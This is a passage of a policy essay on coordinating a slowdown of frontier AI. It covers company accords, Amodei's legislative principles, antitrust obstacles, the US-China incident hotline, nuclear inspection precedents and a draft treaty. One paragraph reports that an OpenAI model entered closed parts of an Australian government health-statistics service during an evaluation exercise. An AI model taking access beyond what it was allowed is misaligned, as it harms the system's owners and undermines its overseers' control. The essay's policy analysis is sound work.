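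The accord may be more useful as a starting point. The companies also agreed to develop common standards and best practices, and Altman has cited that promise as grounds for discussing perplexity limits. External auditors who already review a company's safety controls could later review its use of compute too.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

A law would also bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for such a law, which Amodei published in November 2026. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and set rules for pacing the frontier more generally.

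Amodei has also proposed a waiting period after a new model finishes training. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. With a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, a company would lose 12 to 18 days of progress if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 60 to 90 days if it would double the pace. A company that finished a model every three months and waited 90 days would always be doing its research with the previous model.

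Rivals could check a waiting period more easily than a capability score, because it depends on dates. Embedded evaluators could confirm when a model finished training and when staff first used it for research. Dean and Larsen think their compute logs could provide the same dates, since they record which model ran each task. A company could still gain by finishing several small models in quick succession, so the law would have to define "new model" carefully.

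An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. The essay backs three bills on chips and export controls for that purpose. An American law would reassure a company that fears only its American competitors, but a company that fears being overtaken by China would first have to accept Amodei's view of the American lead.

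The prospects for AI legislation improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to be more willing to pass it once they take control in January, but notes that the White House may resist. Trump has dismissed earlier calls for regulation.

### What a rival would learn from each

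| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limits | Loss after pretraining, with other measures to be agreed | No one outside the companies, in OpenAI's version | Roughly how strong a company's pretrained models are |
| Compute disclosure | Nothing by itself, but it makes a cap on research compute possible to check | An outside auditor | How a company divides its compute, every two weeks |
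| Coordinated pausing | Work related to a dangerous capability | Each company, a shared auditor or the government | That a model somewhere has failed a test |
| White House Accord | Nothing about pace | Internal and external auditors, and company boards | That a company has agreed to have controls |
| Amodei's principles | Pace, including AI's role in building AI | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whether a company is following the law |

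Compute disclosure is the most promising of these measures for a developer that would hold back if its rivals did. It would show whether the rivals had moved resources away from the race, without revealing how they train. It would miss improvements that need little compute, but a perplexity score could catch some of those, so using both would work better than using either alone.

### The antitrust obstacle

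American companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't consider whether the agreement did any good. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a coordinated delay in releasing models could look like an agreement to restrict output, which can also be illegal *per se*. Even when courts weigh benefits against harms, they tend not to accept arguments based on public safety.

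A company that slows down by itself takes much less legal risk than one that makes a joint promise to slow down. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each lab could adopt on its own. But a company in an assurance game wants to know that the others are committed before it stops, and exchanging those commitments creates the legal problem.

The uncertainty already affects less ambitious kinds of cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting an opinion from either agency can take months.

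A company that doesn't want to cooperate can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries play a part. Its writers helped develop the proposed remedy, so they have some reason to stress the legal obstacle, but Meserole's testimony suggests the obstacle is real.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks. These risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of the other dangers.

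That wording would cover perplexity limits, caps on research compute and coordinated pauses, but the conditions are strict. Before starting a joint slowdown, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with only an insubstantial part of the action, if any, serving another aim.

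A company with mixed motives could find this hard to prove. Suppose the leading developer joined a pause because it feared losing control of its models, but its executives also wrote emails about protecting its lead. A competitor left out of the agreement could quote those emails in court. The requirement makes a sham agreement riskier, which should reassure rivals, but it might also deter companies that mostly mean well.

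The government could still stop a sincere agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Those risks include threatening uses and development of AI by China. An administration opposed to a slowdown could therefore argue that the pause would help Chinese developers catch up. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret from the public, so foreign rivals could not learn from them what the companies had promised.

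The bill's sponsors have said more about China than about slowing down. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. This may help it pass, but Chinese developers might see the bill as permission for American companies to combine against them, even though it would also let those companies slow down.

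The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), a page that tracks its progress. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a matching bill in the House. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The last comparable law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Congress passed it 20 months after the two antitrust agencies announced in 2014 that they had no objection to such sharing.

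A legal requirement would avoid most of this trouble, because companies that slow down to comply with a statute do not need to agree with one another.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics worry that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company of Anthropic's size could also afford audits, compute logs and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up could.

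Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The November principles are evidence against this. In them, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal standard and immunity from lawsuits. Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, also responded favourably to the September plan, though a slowdown might give them time to catch up.

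Some limits protect the leading company more than others. Under a capability limit, the leader stops first and its competitors can continue until they reach the same point, so its lead shrinks. A cap on the share of compute that goes to research preserves the companies' ranking. If one company has ten times as many chips as another and both spend 20% on research, the first still has ten times as much research compute. A start-up would have good reason to object to that cap unless it applied only to companies above a certain size.

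## Agreements between states

An American law or a pact among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, but the American and Chinese governments could make promises to each other. The two countries have begun to talk about AI, though neither has agreed to limit it. Proposals range from an emergency hotline, which needs almost no verification, to a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence and put inspectors in every large data centre.

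### Confidence-building measures

A *confidence-building measure* is a step that makes a state's behaviour easier for its rivals to predict, usually without limiting its weapons. The best-known one is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up after slow communication during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made a nuclear war more likely. CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) recounts that they signed a memorandum in June 1963 and opened the line that August. It carried encrypted telegrams, although people called it the red telephone. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American carrier aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leaders why the planes were in the air.

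Army exercises caused similar worries, because they look like preparations for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union, the United States and most of Europe agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, raised the notice to six weeks and let states send inspectors. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its soil, but in 1987 it agreed to let Americans inspect its missile bases. Accepting inspections of exercises may have made this larger step easier, although Gorbachev's rise to power helps to explain both.

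In 2023 OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists the participants' suggestions. Governments and companies have since adopted some of them.

| Measure | Purpose | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Explain an accident before the other side reacts | The United States and China have agreed to set one up |
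| Incident sharing | Let others learn from a failure | California makes large developers report serious incidents to the state, but rival governments have no such arrangement |
| System cards and similar reports | Describe a model's abilities and testing | Routine at the leading American companies, less common in China |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Show which images and text came from AI | China has required labels since September 2025 |
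| Joint red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and table-top exercises | Find weaknesses, rehearse a crisis | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Give everyone the same tests | The UK's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software |

Most of this progress has been within one country or among companies that already deal with one another, and none of the organisations named in the workshop's report is Chinese. Shoker and colleagues argue that voluntary measures suit a fast-changing technology because governments can start small, revise the measures easily and turn them into formal rules later. But governments can drop voluntary measures just as easily, so they offer little protection against a rival whose intentions change.

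### The agreement of September 2026

The hotline is the first item on that list to link the two main rivals, the United States and China. On 26 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the hotline for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The Chinese version, two sentences in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), says the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up "a communication channel for AI-related incidents".

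The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said that the two presidents preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using the older term. Neither government's account mentions any limit on training.

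Chinese and US officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed that talks had resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations.

Neither government has publicly explained how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said who will staff it, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, that time had been short and that they planned to settle specifics in November. The open questions in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* include what counts as a major risk, how quickly a country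 must report one, and what happens if it doesn't. Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that China does not want the United States to define the threshold alone. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running, whereas Huxiu described it as still a concept.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there was apparently no separate round of the dialogue that month. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls for coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account includes no mechanism for doing so.

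The Americans described two agreements that the Chinese account does not mention. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up common safety rules for AI (Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致*, 2026). A day earlier, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

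On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have reported a session by early December. They may have met privately, but that would do little to reassure outsiders. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a warning can correct

An incident earlier in 2026 shows why a channel could be valuable. According to a CNN report relayed by CCTV, a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The military had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the claim and found the mistake. According to Huxiu, the ship was Chinese. If the military had boarded it, American officials would have needed to explain themselves to Beijing within minutes.

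AI agents can also cause incidents that look like attacks. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were closed to the public. Chinese officials who found such an agent in their own computers might suspect American intelligence.

Suppose that 30 of 100 such intrusions are deliberate and 70 are accidents. Suppose also that a government promptly warns the other side after 90% of accidents, and that an attacker sends a false warning only 20% of the time, because the technical details in it might expose the operation. The victim would then receive 69 warnings, six of them false. A warning would lower the probability that an intrusion was deliberate from 30% to about 9%.

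But the absence of a warning would make the victim more suspicious. Of the 31 intrusions without a warning, 24 would be attacks, so the victim would put the chance of an attack at 77%. A government that thought an accident too minor to report would look like an attacker, so the vague threshold for reporting is a serious weakness. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in EconoTimes, also warns that without shared criteria for reporting, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

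The channel cannot show what either country is training. If Washington asked whether a Chinese company was close to superintelligence, Beijing would have reason to say no either way. A warning after an accident is more believable because it can include details the other side can check, such as which accounts the agent used and how to shut it down.

### How nuclear inspectors got in

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for agreements that limit training. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states came to accept inspections and whether they could do the same for AI.

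The United States and the Soviet Union took about forty years to agree to inspect each other's missile sites. In 1946 the United States proposed international control and inspection of atomic facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and each checked the other's compliance by satellite, which did not require the other's permission. They began inspecting each other's missile sites only under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and extended the inspections to long-range missiles in the treaty they signed in 1991.

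Inspections meant to stop other countries from building nuclear bombs developed in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, at first inspected individual research reactors. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, it checked all the nuclear material that member states declared. In 1991 its inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, working largely at undeclared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that made it much easier to investigate suspicious sites.

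Baker finds that all the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. These strong systems have no known major failures, and they caught the few known attempts at serious violations. That record is encouraging, but it covers few cases and leaves out any violations that went unnoticed. A system that catches only half of violations on average would still have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three.

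Two kinds of preparation could make the process quicker for AI. Engineers could develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments could set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers that they could extend quickly if they became alarmed. For example, the United States and China might let each other count the chips in one older data centre. They would learn little about the race, but they would have to settle who could enter, what instruments inspectors could carry and who would resolve disputes.

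Baker argues that these preparations would leave only obstacles that states have overcome before. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections do. Nobody can say how many of the forty years these preparations would save, because much of the delay came from hostility between governments rather than a lack of instruments.

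### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can detect that uranium has been removed from a store by comparing the amount left with the store's records. Copying a model's weights leaves no such shortfall, because the original stays in place. A country could therefore pass every inspection of its data centres while running a copy of a banned model elsewhere, on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

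The quantity that inspectors have to watch for also changes much faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. A simple bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1945, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training became three times as efficient each year, developers could achieve nine times as much under the same computation limit after two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

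Baker avoids part of this problem by considering only training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He also expected states to accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority. That priority has risen since 2023, but governments now also have more to lose by slowing down.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers could make further progress safe. People could keep using existing models.

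| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed if the developer declares the run and accepts monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 on further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the maximum for a new model. The separate limit on further training would stop developers from using reinforcement learning to get around the main limit.

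To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group of chips just under this threshold poses little danger. But 1,000 hidden H100s could do it in a month, and a site that small is hard to find. The treaty would therefore depend on finding nearly all the chips that companies had already bought.

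Scher and colleagues would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Without that ban, better training methods would steadily weaken the limits. If any country, including a non-member, tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force.

The research ban is the hardest part to verify. Researchers can develop a new training method with few chips and describe it in a short document. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and surveillance of scientists, which many democracies would resist. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might reveal it.

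Enforcing an agreement by force brings back the dangers of the sabotage standoff, since a mistaken accusation could start a war. A treaty would help by giving the accused a chance to respond before force is used, but the most urgent cases would leave the least time for that. The world would also lose whatever more capable models would have contributed to medicine and science, and that loss could be enormous if those models would have been safe.

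Scher and colleagues conceded that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic a year later makes that warning more pressing.

### A lead first, or an agreement first

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

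A lead would make an agreement less risky for the United States, but it could make China less willing to sign. Suppose the two countries consider a cap on large training runs. A country that restrained while the other cheated would lose 8 compared with a mutual race. A country that raced while the other restrained would lose 2 compared with mutual restraint. Each country's restraint threshold, the probability of the other's restraint above which it does better to restrain, is then 8/10, or 80%. If a lead cut the American loss from being cheated to 4, the American threshold would fall to 67%. But if the same lead raised the Chinese loss to 16, the Chinese threshold would rise to 89%.

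Export controls could also make an agreement harder to verify, because foreign suppliers' records do not cover chips that China makes itself. Chinese commentators told Asia Times (2026) that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent lent this view some support, saying that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it can buy with a licence, because it was building its own supply. He also thought China was probably many years behind, so the controls may gain time but make China's computing power harder to count later.

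The United States could still offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections, which would give China a reason to accept. This is unlikely for now because, according to Huxiu, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, has kept the controls off the agenda.

### What Chinese officials have said

Xi objects to relying on a lead for protection. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xinhua's official account of the September talks, reports him saying that China and the United States should use their strengths and not guard against each other. He may be sincerely describing the security dilemma, but the statement would also suit a country that wanted its rival to lower its guard.

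China wants AI rules to come mainly from the United Nations. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this in September while welcoming direct talks with the United States (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). In November another spokesperson, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Chinese officials might therefore prefer an inspection agency open to every country to a coalition like the one in the draft treaty. Such an agency would be compatible with UN-led rules, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has almost universal membership and reports to the United Nations.

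None of these statements mentions inspecting data centres or training runs. The closest is Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that a country should face consequences for failing to report an incident, and even that would not require inspectors. China has accepted inspectors in other fields, and has admitted them to its chemical plants since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Its silence on AI inspections may mean that it opposes them, or only that nobody has made it a serious offer.

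### How good the checks have to be

The restraint threshold gives a rough idea of how much verification each kind of agreement needs. The payoffs below are invented. Suppose that before any checks, each country is 50% confident that the other will comply, and that the checks wrongly flag one honest country in ten. The last column gives the share of cheating countries that the checks must catch for a clean result to raise that confidence to the threshold.

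| Agreement | Loss from being cheated (P − S) | Loss from racing against a rival that restrains (R − T) | Restraint threshold | Cheats the checks must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 1 | 4 | 20% | None |
| Shared safety tests | 3 | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Cap on large training runs | 8 | 2 | 80% | 78% |
| Halt to work on superintelligence | 38 | 2 | 95% | 95% |

A country loses little if its rival misuses a channel for reporting incidents, so governments can agree on one without checks. Evaluators whom both sides trusted could probably catch 40% of violations of a safety-testing agreement. Chip counts, sensors and intelligence agencies together might catch 78% of large forbidden training runs, once engineers have shown that the sensors work in full-sized data centres. Nobody has a method that would catch 95% of secret research.

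Earlier cooperation could make these targets much easier to reach. If a few years of honest incident reports and shared tests raised each country's starting confidence from 50% to 80%, checks on a training cap would need to catch only 10% of cheats, and checks on a halt would need to catch 81%. But a country planning to cheat later could also behave well in these small agreements, so its rival should gain less confidence from a perfect record than the record might suggest.

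A government that expected a race to end in disaster for everyone would have lower thresholds. If its losses in the last row were 10 and 30 instead of 38 and 2, its threshold for a halt would be 25%, and it could sign with no inspections. It would still want inspections if it suspected that the other government was less afraid.
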